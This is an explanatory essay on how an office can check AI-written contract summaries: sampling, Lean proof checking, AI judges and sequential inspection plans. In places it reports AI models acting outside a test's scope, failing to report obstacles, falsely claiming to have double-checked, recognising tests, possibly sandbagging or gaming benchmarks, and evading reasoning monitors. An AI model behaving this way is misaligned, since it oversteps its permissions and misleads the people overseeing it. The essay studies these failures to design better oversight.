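In Kotte's tests with gradual change, a fixed threshold broke the limit in 15 of 25 set-ups and an adaptive one in only one. When the outputs came from an entirely different dataset, both kinds of threshold broke a 10% limit on errors among the outputs that passed in 14 of 16 cases. That was a severe test, because the models got 40% to 84% of the new cases wrong, so any method that kept to the limit would have had to refer at least a third of them. The adaptive rule as Kotte prints it also makes passing easier after an error, when it should make it harder. If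 the experiments used that version, they are poor evidence about what adaptation can do.

Kotte also proves that no method can guarantee the limit at all times, under any possible change, if it passes outputs and gets feedback only on whether those were right. People may already have used the outputs by the time the errors are found. A different method kept to the limit in all 16 cases. It also received the correct results for referred outputs, and it passed nothing until it had enough evidence. On easier data, it passed 65% to 97% of outputs. But it needs feedback on whether every output was right, including those it has already passed. The office would have to pay for full review after the fact, so the method makes sense mainly where a program can do the checking.

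## Outputs that a machine can check

A mathematician can run a proof written in a formal language through a proof checker. If the checker accepts it, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof, or whether the author was honest. Few outputs allow such a complete check, but a program can often test part of an output for far less than the $10 the office pays its paralegal.

### What a proof checker confirms

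Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs. Its kernel, a fairly small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Readers therefore don't need to follow the steps themselves, and some proofs are far too long to read. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes one by Anthropic's models that runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Readers still need to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant, and that the proof doesn't rest on an unproved assumption.

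In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The result means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

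Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced an earlier proof of the same conjecture in 2019. Aaronson, in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, thought their 19-page paper looked approachable and clear, but the proof turned out to be wrong. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he believed the new proof before understanding it himself because Lean had accepted it and human experts had gone over it and understood it.

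Lean can't confirm that the statement it checked is the conjecture people cared about. The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree d whose inputs are bits, with values between 0 and 1 and variance v. It says that flipping some bit changes the value, on average, by at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are. If the Lean version let this minimum shrink as the number of bits grew, Lean would still accept a proof of it, but the proof would be easy and would settle nothing about quantum computers. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports that PSI formalised both its main theorem and its version of the original conjecture. This makes it easier to compare the Lean statement with the original conjecture, but a person still has to do the comparison.

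InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version and that Jim Halverson checked the proof. Halverson helped lead PSI's work, so his check was not independent. Four outside researchers who had proved a special case in August also read the proof, sent comments and wrote a shorter exposition. They can explain to other mathematicians why the theorem is true, which a Lean check doesn't do.

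### What "checked in Lean" leaves open

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice the error quickly, but some statements are much longer. The definitions needed to state the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, take about 5,600 lines in one AI-written library.

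Lean code may also prove less than the paper it comes with. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said the code stated those theorems, but a reader could easily assume it did.

Even if the statement is right, the written argument may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI translating a proof into Lean can change its meaning to get Lean to accept it. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. This matters a lot to anyone who wants to reuse the written argument, though little to someone who only wants to know whether the formal theorem is true.

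Unproved assumptions are easier to find. Lean records the axioms that each proof depends on, so a reader can look for unfamiliar ones. Lean can't check whether an added axiom is consistent with the others, and an axiom that contradicts them makes it possible to prove anything.

The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof because its kernel skipped a check. The developers released a fix within an hour of the bug report. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws. Still, by late November nobody had needed to retract an AI result that Lean had certified, though several uncertified ones had been withdrawn. This is encouraging, but many of these results are only weeks old and few people have studied them.

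*Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) objects that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is still basically an appeal to authority. This is true of a reader who doesn't follow the proof, but that reader relies on one public program that anyone can run and test, instead of on the honesty and skill of every author.

### Tests and quoted sources

Most software has no formal statement of everything it should do, so programmers test it by running it on sample inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. A passing test shows that the program gave the right result for that input, but not what it will do with other inputs or whether it used a sound method.

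In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) had AI models write programs to analyse electricity grids, and passed a program if the number it produced matched a reference answer. They then used automatic checks and reviews by two power engineers to audit whether 610 of the passing programs had performed the requested analysis. An estimated 81.5% had. The others had made mistakes such as using the wrong network, leaving out a requested change or reading the number from the wrong table.

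A program that leaves out a change can still pass if the change barely affects the number. Requiring a match ten times as close would have removed about 40% of the programs with the wrong method and fewer than 2% of the sound ones. The automatic checks caught about 90% of the wrong programs, but most of their flags were false alarms. At those rates, 1,000 passing programs would include 185 wrong ones. Engineers would have to read more than 330 flagged programs, and about 18 wrong ones would remain among the unflagged ones. Stronger models might do better than the ones in this audit, but an engineer with a new question has no reference answer to compare with.

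The office can't test a contract summary by running it, but it can require the AI to quote the clause behind each item. A program can then easily confirm that the quoted words appear in the contract. This catches invented clauses, but it doesn't show that a clause means what the summary says or that no later amendment overrides it. It also doesn't catch omissions. If the AI leaves out the liability cap, there is no quotation to check. A similar program that looked up court cases would have caught the invented ones in the lawyer's filing, but not a real case cited for something the court never decided.

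### A second AI as judge

A second AI model can judge whether a summary matches the meaning of a clause. Such judges can do better than people. Anthropic's classifier, for example, blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 testers did. But a judge can be wrong, and it may accept a claim because the material it receives includes a statement that someone has already checked the claim.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked AI models whether pieces of computer code had security flaws. Each piece came in a vulnerable version and a repaired one, with notes in the style of a code-analysis tool. Some notes were false assurances, which said a missing safety check was present. Others were false alarms, which said an existing check was missing. The models could refute both kinds by reading the code.

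The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised the share of repaired functions that it correctly judged safe from 67% to 79%, apparently because it searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. In a later test of seven other models, false assurances significantly lowered detection for four, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy for any model.

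When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It therefore seems to have missed many of the false assurances earlier because it didn't check them, rather than because it is harder to establish that something is absent.

Telling the models to treat the notes as unverified didn't reliably help. It worked better to have the model check every claim in a separate step and then show it which claims the code contradicted. On new code with false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions from 54% to 66%. A second model, qwen-plus, improved by only six points, which could have been chance.

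The office should therefore remove remarks such as "I have double-checked clause 14" before a judge sees the summary, and have the judge check each item against the contract separately. To find omissions, the judge also has to list the contract's important terms before it reads the summary.

### When two checkers share errors

A judge is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the summary. Suppose ten of the month's 1,000 summaries are wrong. An unrelated judge that misses a fifth of errors at random would pass two of them on average. A copy of the AI that wrote the summaries may repeat the misreadings behind six of the errors. It would then pass those six and a fifth of the other four, for an average of 6.8.

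| Judges | Faulty summaries that get through |
|---|---|
| One unrelated judge | 2.0 |
| Two unrelated judges | 0.4 |
| One copy | 6.8 |
| Two copies | 6.2 |
| One copy and one unrelated judge | 1.4 |

If each judge costs $1 a summary, adding a second copy costs $1,000 and prevents about $320 of losses. Adding an unrelated judge instead costs the same and prevents about $2,700. A model from another company may still share some errors. The office can measure this overlap by giving the judge old summaries with errors that clients later reported.

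The false Collatz disproof showed that different proof checkers can share a bug. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that a second checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because its developer had copied the relevant part of the kernel's design. A third, nanoda, had been written independently and didn't have that bug. An outdated version of nanoda still accepted the disproof, but only because the disproof also exploited a second, unrelated bug. Lean's developers have since made it easy to run several checkers on the same proof. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one that has a formal proof of its own consistency. Another version of it uses a different programming language, so the two are unlikely to be affected by the same compiler bug.

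### Explanations that make checking easier

If the paralegal does the checking, the AI can still make it quicker. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an AI's explanations help people who take its advice only when the explanations make the answer easier to verify. A clause number beside the notice period shows the paralegal where to check it. A paragraph about why 90-day notice periods are common makes the summary more persuasive but no easier to check.

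Research on people gives the argument some support. Liu and Gao cite some studies in which explanations increased overreliance, and others in which explanations reduced it when verifying the answer was easier than doing the task alone. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence but not their ability to spot wrong answers, which also fits the argument.

Making an answer easy to verify may not be enough, however. In one of Liu and Gao's tests, the notes quoted every line of code they cited, which put the false assurances next to the lines that contradicted them. The AI models still missed just as many flaws. People might do better, but a paralegal in a hurry could also skip a quotation printed beside the summary.

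Fok and Weld's claim that explanations are useful only if they help people verify an answer may also be too strong. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at spotting wrong answers when the wording matched the model's confidence, although the wording didn't make the answers easier to verify. Fok and Weld could reply that a statement of confidence isn't an explanation.

### What a $1 check changes

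Suppose a quotation check and an unrelated AI judge together cost $1 a summary and catch 80% of errors, the same share as the paralegal. The break-even error rate then falls from 2.5% to 1/(0.8 × 500), or 0.25%. The table compares the monthly costs, leaving out false alarms for now.

| Error rate | No review | $1 check | $10 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,000 | $2,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.3% | $1,500 | $1,300 | $10,300 |
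| 0.1% | $500 | $1,100 | $10,100 |

The AI's current error rate of 1% is too low to justify having the paralegal check every summary, but the $1 automated check saves the office $3,000 a month. The automated check would still save money at an error rate of 0.3%.

False alarms add work because someone has to look into them. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of the sound summaries, the paralegal has to open about 50 more contracts a month. Including this work and the time spent confirming real errors raises the break-even rate to about 0.38%. This is still far below 2.5%, so the office can tolerate a judge that raises a fair number of false alarms.

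A cheap check can be worthwhile even if it catches few errors. If matching quotations costs five cents a summary and catches one in every 20 errors, and a missed error costs $500, the check breaks even when 0.2% of summaries contain an error: 0.05/(0.05 × 500). Matching quotations can't find omissions, though, so the paralegal still has to read a random sample of the summaries that passed.

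## When the checked outputs differ from the unchecked ones

A paralegal who reads a random sample of summaries learns something about the ones nobody reads. The inference has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Someone drew the sample at random from all the outputs.
2. The AI behaves the same way whether or not anyone will check an output.
3. The check can detect the errors that matter.
4. The unchecked outputs therefore contain errors at about the same rate as the checked ones.

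A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the error rate among the kind of outputs that get checked. If the unchecked outputs differ, that estimate can still be wrong for them, however large the sample is.

### Drawing from the right list

A random draw is easy once the office has a complete list to draw from. Suppose the AI fails to open 20 of the 1,000 contracts in a folder and summarises the other 980. No sample of those summaries can include the missing contracts. Counting the summaries would reveal that 20 are missing, but not that the AI had summarised another 30 contracts without reading their annexes. The paralegal should therefore draw contracts instead of summaries, and take each one, with its attachments, from the office's own files.

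The problem is worse with agents that act on their own. If an agent writes the log of its actions and a reviewer samples from that log, the reviewer can check only the actions the agent recorded.

### Drawing the sample afterwards

If the paralegal picks 100 contracts on the first of the month and puts them in a folder called "quality control", the AI might treat them differently, if only because it reads the folder name. If the paralegal instead draws the sample after the AI has written all the summaries, the draw can't affect any of them. The error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate in that month's batch, however the AI behaves and whatever it can infer about the office.

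This protection covers only the batch the sample came from. Many offices test an AI on old contracts before using it, and those contracts may contain signs of a test, such as blacked-out client names or questions typical of public benchmarks. Suppose the AI gets 1% of such contracts wrong but 5% of live ones. An office that relied on the test would stop checking and expect to lose $5,000 a month. It would actually lose $25,000, while full review would have cost $15,000. A spot-check of 100 live summaries would find about four errors, but the office would have expected one at most.

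An AI may do better on test contracts than on live ones without trying to deceive anyone, because the test contracts are tidier or closer to its training data.

### Signs of a test

AI developers can't rely on live samples alone, because they have to judge a model before releasing it and because even one harmful act may be too many. They also test models in staged situations, so premise 2 depends on whether a model can tell that a situation is staged. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

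OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to Forkast, the safety lab Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

Suppose a model behaves well in all of 100 test runs, but 41 of them contain signs that it recognised the test. Disregarding those 41 leaves 59 clean runs, enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves in at most about 5% of cases. With all 100 runs, that limit would be about 3%, so the loss is modest. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, "including silently". Nobody can say how many of the 59 runs to disregard for that reason.

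Good test results are hard to interpret if a model can recognise the test. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The newer model may be much better behaved, or it may be better at recognising this kind of test. Cotra (2026) argues more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

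The same disagreement arose over a more serious case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models were aware of the test. The improvement should carry over to real use if it comes from training, but may not if it comes from awareness of the test.

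A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes premise 2 false only if the model can tell tests from real work. A model that suspected a test just as often during real work would have no reason to behave differently there, so its test results would still be representative. A figure such as 41.1% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use.

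Evidence from ordinary use avoids some of this difficulty. OpenAI says it monitors all the work involving tools that GPT-6 Astra does for outside customers, and that this takes a significant amount of computing. In some tests, though, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Monitors that look only at actions work better on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. The office's paralegal is in a similar position to these action-only monitors, because comparing a summary with a contract doesn't require knowing how the AI produced the summary.

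### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers didn't intend. The evaluation group METR reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

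The argument from limited capabilities is attractive because it relies less on premise 2. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan won't do so, whether or not anyone is watching. But testers have to measure those capabilities, and a model could perform below its ability on the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that they might have more than the company believes. The argument also weakens as models improve. METR relied partly on limited capabilities in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerned the much weaker Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

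Anthropic's report also distinguishes misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It calls severe, undetected misalignment of the pervasive kind very unlikely, but claims only that the expected harm from the context-dependent kind is low. One would expect the more cautious claim if premise 2 is the weak point, because a context-dependent fault might never appear in a test, whereas almost any sample of behaviour would reveal a pervasive one. The report concedes that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

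METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so their evidence was already a selection, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the conclusions stayed the same. Readers of the public report had, in effect, a non-random sample. The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

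An office can use the capability argument on a small scale. If its AI can write summaries but can't email clients or alter files, the worst it can do is write a bad summary, even when nobody checks.

### Hazards nobody asked about

Even if the office samples live outputs at random, it learns nothing about errors that the check can't detect. Omissions are the clearest example, because an output can be accurate in every line and still leave out what matters most.

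In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four models 64 written radiology cases. Each case described a lung nodule and a separate dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When Shin asked for all significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. Lack of ability doesn't explain the omissions, since the models could evidently report these findings when asked more broadly.

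Shin then adapted an experiment on people, in which viewers counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Shin pasted a star or a faint disc onto chest images and had the same four models count pairs of ribs in them. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything in the image. Two of the 12 original images were duplicates and two weren't X-rays, but leaving them out didn't change the direction of the results.

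A third instruction told the models to report the nodule and nothing else, and under it no model mentioned the danger in any of the 64 cases. Saying that the models were only following instructions is a good defence of that behaviour. The defence is weaker when a doctor asks for a detailed work-up and would obviously want to hear about a collapsed lung. Shin replies that people's omissions come from instructions too. In one study, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists asked to rule out melanoma missed signs of iron toxicity.

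Most of these models are old, and the gap isn't inevitable. It ranged from minimal to complete across all seven models Shin tested, and one flagship model reliably reported the danger despite the narrow task. The gap didn't shrink steadily as models got larger.

The office could easily create such a gap. Suppose its summary template has fields for the notice period, renewal date and liability cap, and a lease also lets the landlord end the tenancy if the building is sold. An AI that fills in the template correctly won't mention that clause. A paralegal who checks the three fields will mark the summary as correct, so the office will never record this kind of error. Shin added a second process that asked an open question about what was important in the case. In a trial with 24 scenarios, it restored every omitted finding. The office could similarly ask a separate AI what else in the lease a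 tenant would want to know, and have the paralegal answer the same question for some of the sampled contracts.

### Unreported obstacles

An AI can also leave out facts about its own work. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that in two tests, both GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

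A change of this kind can lower an AI's estimated error rate while its true error rate rises. Suppose the office's AI makes 50 errors a month, 40 wrong entries and ten omissions, and full review catches 95% of the wrong entries but only 20% of the omissions. The paralegals find 40 of the 50 errors, their usual 80%. An update then cuts the wrong entries to ten and raises the omissions to 50. The paralegals now find about 20 of the 60 errors. A manager who still assumes they find 80% will estimate an error rate of 2.4%, just below break-even, when the true rate is 6%.

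If the manager stops the checks, the errors will cost $30,000 a month. Keeping the old check would have cost at least as much in total, because it missed most of the omissions. If the paralegal instead listed the contract's terms before opening the summary, each check might cost $15. If this new check caught 80% of both kinds of error, the total monthly cost, including the checks, would fall to $21,000.

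Asking the AI what it did can't replace such a check. ChatGPT told a lawyer it had double-checked court cases that it had invented, so a reviewer who relied on its answer would have passed them.

### Mistakes that persuade the checker

Some wrong answers convince the people who see them. Shin cites a study of chest X-rays in which doctors given inaccurate advice did about 40% worse than those given accurate advice, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague.

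Training can unintentionally increase the share of errors that checkers miss. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, and the people who rate its answers notice 80 of them. If training on those ratings removes nine-tenths of the noticeable errors and none of the others, 8 noticeable errors and 20 others remain. A checker with the same abilities as the raters now catches 8 of the 28 errors, or 29%, instead of 80%. The office should therefore measure its detection rate again after an update, even one that improves the model. It should also help to use a different check from the one the vendor trained against, such as comparing the output with what the landlord later says.

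### Why spot checks deter people

People tend to take more care when they think their work might be checked, so spot checks affect their errors as well as measuring them. Game theorists study this effect with the inspection game. Suppose a paralegal writes the summaries by hand and can either read each contract carefully, which takes $10 worth of effort, or skim it. Skimming costs the office $50 on average. A manager can spend $10 to check a summary, which always reveals skimming and prevents the loss. A paralegal caught skimming loses $100 of bonus, which goes to a colleague.

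| | Manager checks | Manager doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegal reads carefully | Office −$10, paralegal −$10 | Office $0, paralegal −$10 |
| Paralegal skims | Office −$10, paralegal −$100 | Office −$50, paralegal $0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the manager never checks, the paralegal gains by skimming. If the paralegal always skims, the manager gains by checking every summary. The paralegal then gains by reading carefully, which makes the checks a waste of money. The only stable outcome is for both to vary their choices at random. The manager checks 10% of summaries, so skimming saves the paralegal $10 but risks an average loss of $10. The paralegal skims 20% of them, so a $10 check prevents an average loss of $10.

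If the forfeited bonus is doubled, the manager can halve the checks to 5%, but the paralegal still skims 20% of contracts, because that figure depends only on the manager's costs. With the original bonus, the office does far better if the manager commits to checking 11% of summaries. Skimming then costs the paralegal $11 on average and saves only $10, so the paralegal is better off reading every contract carefully. For 1,000 summaries, the checks cost $1,100 a month, compared with $10,000 in checks and losses without the commitment. The all-or-none rule, under which spot-checking is never the cheapest policy, assumes that checks don't change how anyone works.

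### Whether deterrence works on an AI

A check deters someone only if they expect it, care about the consequence and could have acted differently. An AI that misreads a clause hasn't chosen to, so a penalty won't make it read better, and it has no bonus to lose. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model after bad results, though an office that buys its AI can't. It also isn't clear that models generally have stable preferences about being retrained or withdrawn.

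A model that behaves better when it recognises a test is responding to something like the prospect of a check. The office might therefore get better work from it by making every task look as if someone might inspect the result. This would depend on the office's ability to keep checked and unchecked work indistinguishable, because the model would be less reliable whenever it could tell that nobody would look.

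Developers can improve later versions of an AI system by training them to avoid the errors that checkers find. This can work even if checking doesn't deter errors, but it won't correct the errors that checkers miss.

The vendor's staff do respond to money. Suppose the contract makes the vendor pay $100 for each error the office finds, and the office checks a tenth of the summaries and catches 80% of the errors in them. Each error then costs the vendor $8 on average. If a cheaper model would raise the error rate from 1% to 5%, the 40 extra errors in 1,000 summaries a month would cost the vendor $320. The penalty therefore deters the vendor from switching only if the cheaper model would save it less than 32 cents a summary. An office that wants more protection needs a larger penalty or more checks.

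### Most errors are not strategic

Concern about tests and deception may seem excessive for contract summaries. A model that copies a notice period from the wrong clause will do so whether or not the contract looks like a test. Shin describes the omitted findings as the non-strategic counterpart of deception, since the models had no apparent goal to hide. Even Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved during an evaluation, so tests can reveal serious misconduct.

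This reply is right about the average error rate, and a random sample of live summaries, drawn afterwards, gives the office most of what it needs. The reply is less reassuring about rare, expensive acts. If one error in 1,000 were strategic and the office saw ten errors a month, it would meet a strategic one about every eight years. The office could ignore these errors if each cost $500, but at $1 million each they would add $10,000 a month to the expected loss, twice the cost of all the ordinary errors, and no affordable sample would reveal them. Restricting what the AI can access would help more than extra spot checks.

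### What honest self-reports would add

An AI that reliably reported its own problems would give the office information about every output, including those nobody reads. It could also report problems that a reader of the finished summary can't see, such as an annex that failed to open. The usefulness of these reports depends on how many of the errors they cover. If the AI reported only two of the month's ten faulty summaries, the absence of a report would be very weak evidence that a summary was sound.

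The office can measure this on cases where it knows the truth. It could remove an annex from copies of 40 live contracts, include them in the ordinary batch, and count how often the AI flags the missing annex. If the AI flags all 40, the office can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 7% of such gaps. This result applies only to missing annexes. To find out whether the AI also flags its guesses about ambiguous clauses, the office would need a separate test, using contracts that a lawyer has already found ambiguous.

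If every problem the AI reports leads to a complaint, and the vendor trains the next version to produce fewer complaints, the AI may report fewer problems without having fewer. The penalty in the vendor's contract should therefore apply only to errors the office had to find for itself, not to those the AI reported. The office also has to run its test with exactly the instructions it uses for real work, because added instructions changed how often OpenAI's models mentioned obstacles.

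## Reducing review in stages, and restoring it

An office that has good evidence about its AI still has to decide how quickly to reduce its checks and what would make it restore them. Rules written in advance can settle both questions before the office is under pressure from a heavy workload or a vendor. Factories have used such rules since the 1940s.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for inspecting goods that come off a production line one at a time.

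1. Inspect every item until i items in a row have no defect.
2. Then inspect a randomly chosen fraction f of the items. At the first defect, return to step 1.

Suppose the office sets i at 119, the number of clean checks that rules out an error rate of 2.5%, and f at 5%. If the error rate p is steady and the paralegal never misses an error, the average share of summaries that the paralegal checks is

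f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i).

The term (1 − p)^i is the chance that the next i summaries are all correct. The office soon reaches spot-checking and mostly stays there when this chance is close to 1, but full review hardly ever ends when it is close to 0. At an error rate of 1%, full review lasts for 231 summaries on average. Spot-checking then lasts for 2,000, of which the paralegal checks 100. That makes 331 checks in 2,231 summaries, or about 15%.

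| Error rate | Share checked | Share still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.85% |
| 2.5% | 52% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 96% | 0.2% |

The figures in the last column assume that someone corrects every error the paralegal finds. They never exceed about 1.3%, whatever the AI's error rate, because a worse AI triggers more checking.

If the paralegal catches the usual 80% of errors, the shares checked fall to 12% at a 1% error rate and 87% at a 5% error rate. The plan then costs about $5,700 a month at the 1% rate, compared with $5,000 for no review, and $16,300 at the 5% rate, compared with $15,000 for full review. The office therefore pays at most about $1,300 more than it would under the best policy for either rate, without having to know which rate applies. A fixed 10% spot-check would cost $24,000 at the 5% rate.

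The plan reacts more slowly than these averages suggest. If an update raises the error rate from 1% to 5% while the office is spot-checking, the paralegal finds an error only after about 500 more summaries, or half a month. Chance also returns the office to full review about once every 2,500 summaries, even if the AI's error rate stays at 1%. In a version Dodge and Mary Torrey published in 1951, the inspector keeps sampling after a first defect and returns to full inspection only if a second one turns up within a set number of further samples.

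The 1.3% limit depends on the error rate being the same in both phases. Gerald Lieberman worked out the worst case in 1953. Suppose an AI made no mistakes during full review and got every summary wrong during spot-checking. About 19 faulty summaries would get through before the paralegal checked one and returned to full review, where the next 119 would be correct. Over the long run, 19 in 139 summaries would be wrong, or nearly 14%. Ordinary drift would not follow the office's schedule this closely, but an AI that could tell which phase it was in might, so nothing the AI receives should reveal the phase.

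### Switching rules for batches

Many offices receive work in batches, and the international standard ISO 2859-1 has rules for inspecting batches. The buyer inspects a sample from each delivery and refuses the delivery if the sample contains too many defects. Inspection starts at a normal level. It becomes tighter if the buyer refuses two out of five or fewer consecutive deliveries, and returns to normal after the buyer accepts five in a row. If the buyer refuses a total of five deliveries under tightened inspection, the buyer stops taking deliveries until the supplier has fixed the problem.

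Reduced inspection is harder to earn. The supplier needs steady production and 30 points, which takes ten to fifteen good deliveries in a row. Each accepted delivery adds two or three points, depending on the sampling plan, and a delivery that falls short of the required standard resets the score to zero. A single refused delivery ends reduced inspection.

An office that treated each week's summaries as a delivery would therefore wait ten to fifteen weeks before checking less, but could be checking more within two. Being slower to reduce checks than to increase them makes sense when missing a decline does more harm than making some unnecessary checks. The standard also lets the buyer end reduced inspection when production becomes irregular, even if no delivery has failed. For AI, the obvious equivalent of irregular production is a new model version.

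### Telling drift from bad luck

The office has to decide in advance how many clean checks in a row to require. Abraham Wald's sequential test, developed during the Second World War, avoids this by keeping a running score.

Suppose the office wants to know whether the AI's error rate is 1% or 5%. At the usual detection rate, the paralegal finds an error in 0.8% of checks in the first case and 4% in the second. Each error found adds ln(4/0.8), or 1.61, to the score, and each clean check subtracts ln(99.2/96), or 0.033. The office moves to spot-checking if the score falls to −2.94 and keeps full review if it reaches +2.94. With these limits, it has about a 5% chance of being wrong in either direction. Ninety clean checks are enough to pass, and each error found raises that number by 49. The test is designed only to distinguish 1% from 5%, so an AI with an error rate of 2.5% could pass or fail.

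Once spot-checking has begun, a long clean record is a problem because hundreds of old successes can outweigh several recent errors. E. S. Page's 1954 cumulative sum test avoids this by using the same score but keeping it from falling below zero. With an alarm at 3, two errors trigger it if no more than six clean checks separate them, and three errors trigger it if there are no more than 55 clean checks between the first and last. A single error doesn't trigger the alarm, and shouldn't, because an unchanged AI would produce one in about 125 checks.

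At 50 checks a month, any such test takes weeks to detect a moderate decline. The office can also track signals that don't require a paralegal, such as the share of summaries the AI flags, the number of contracts on which two runs disagree, and the mix of contract types. These signals can change when accuracy hasn't, or stay the same while it drops, so a shift in them is a better reason to check an extra 50 summaries that week than to change the policy.

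### What a record is worth after an update

When a vendor replaces the model, the useful part of the old record is the history of earlier updates. After ten harmless updates, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next an 11/12 chance of being harmless too. If a harmless update leaves the error rate at 1% and a harmful one raises it to 5%, the office then needs 68 clean checks to be 99% sure that the new version is as good as the old, compared with 141 if it had started from even odds.

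The office can't be more confident in the new version than it is that the update did no harm, whether it made 500 or 50,000 checks on the old one.

If the vendor keeps the old version available for a few weeks, the office can use the old version's error rate to estimate the new one's. It runs both versions on the same 1,000 contracts and has a program compare the dates, notice periods and liability caps. Suppose they differ on 12 contracts. The paralegal checks those for $120 and finds that only the new version is wrong on eight and only the old version is wrong on four. The new version makes four more errors per 1,000 contracts, so if the old one's error rate was 1%, the new one's is 1.4%. Mistakes that both versions make in the same way don't affect the difference. This method works only if a program can compare the items and the old error rate still holds for this month's contracts.

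### Utah's prescription pilot

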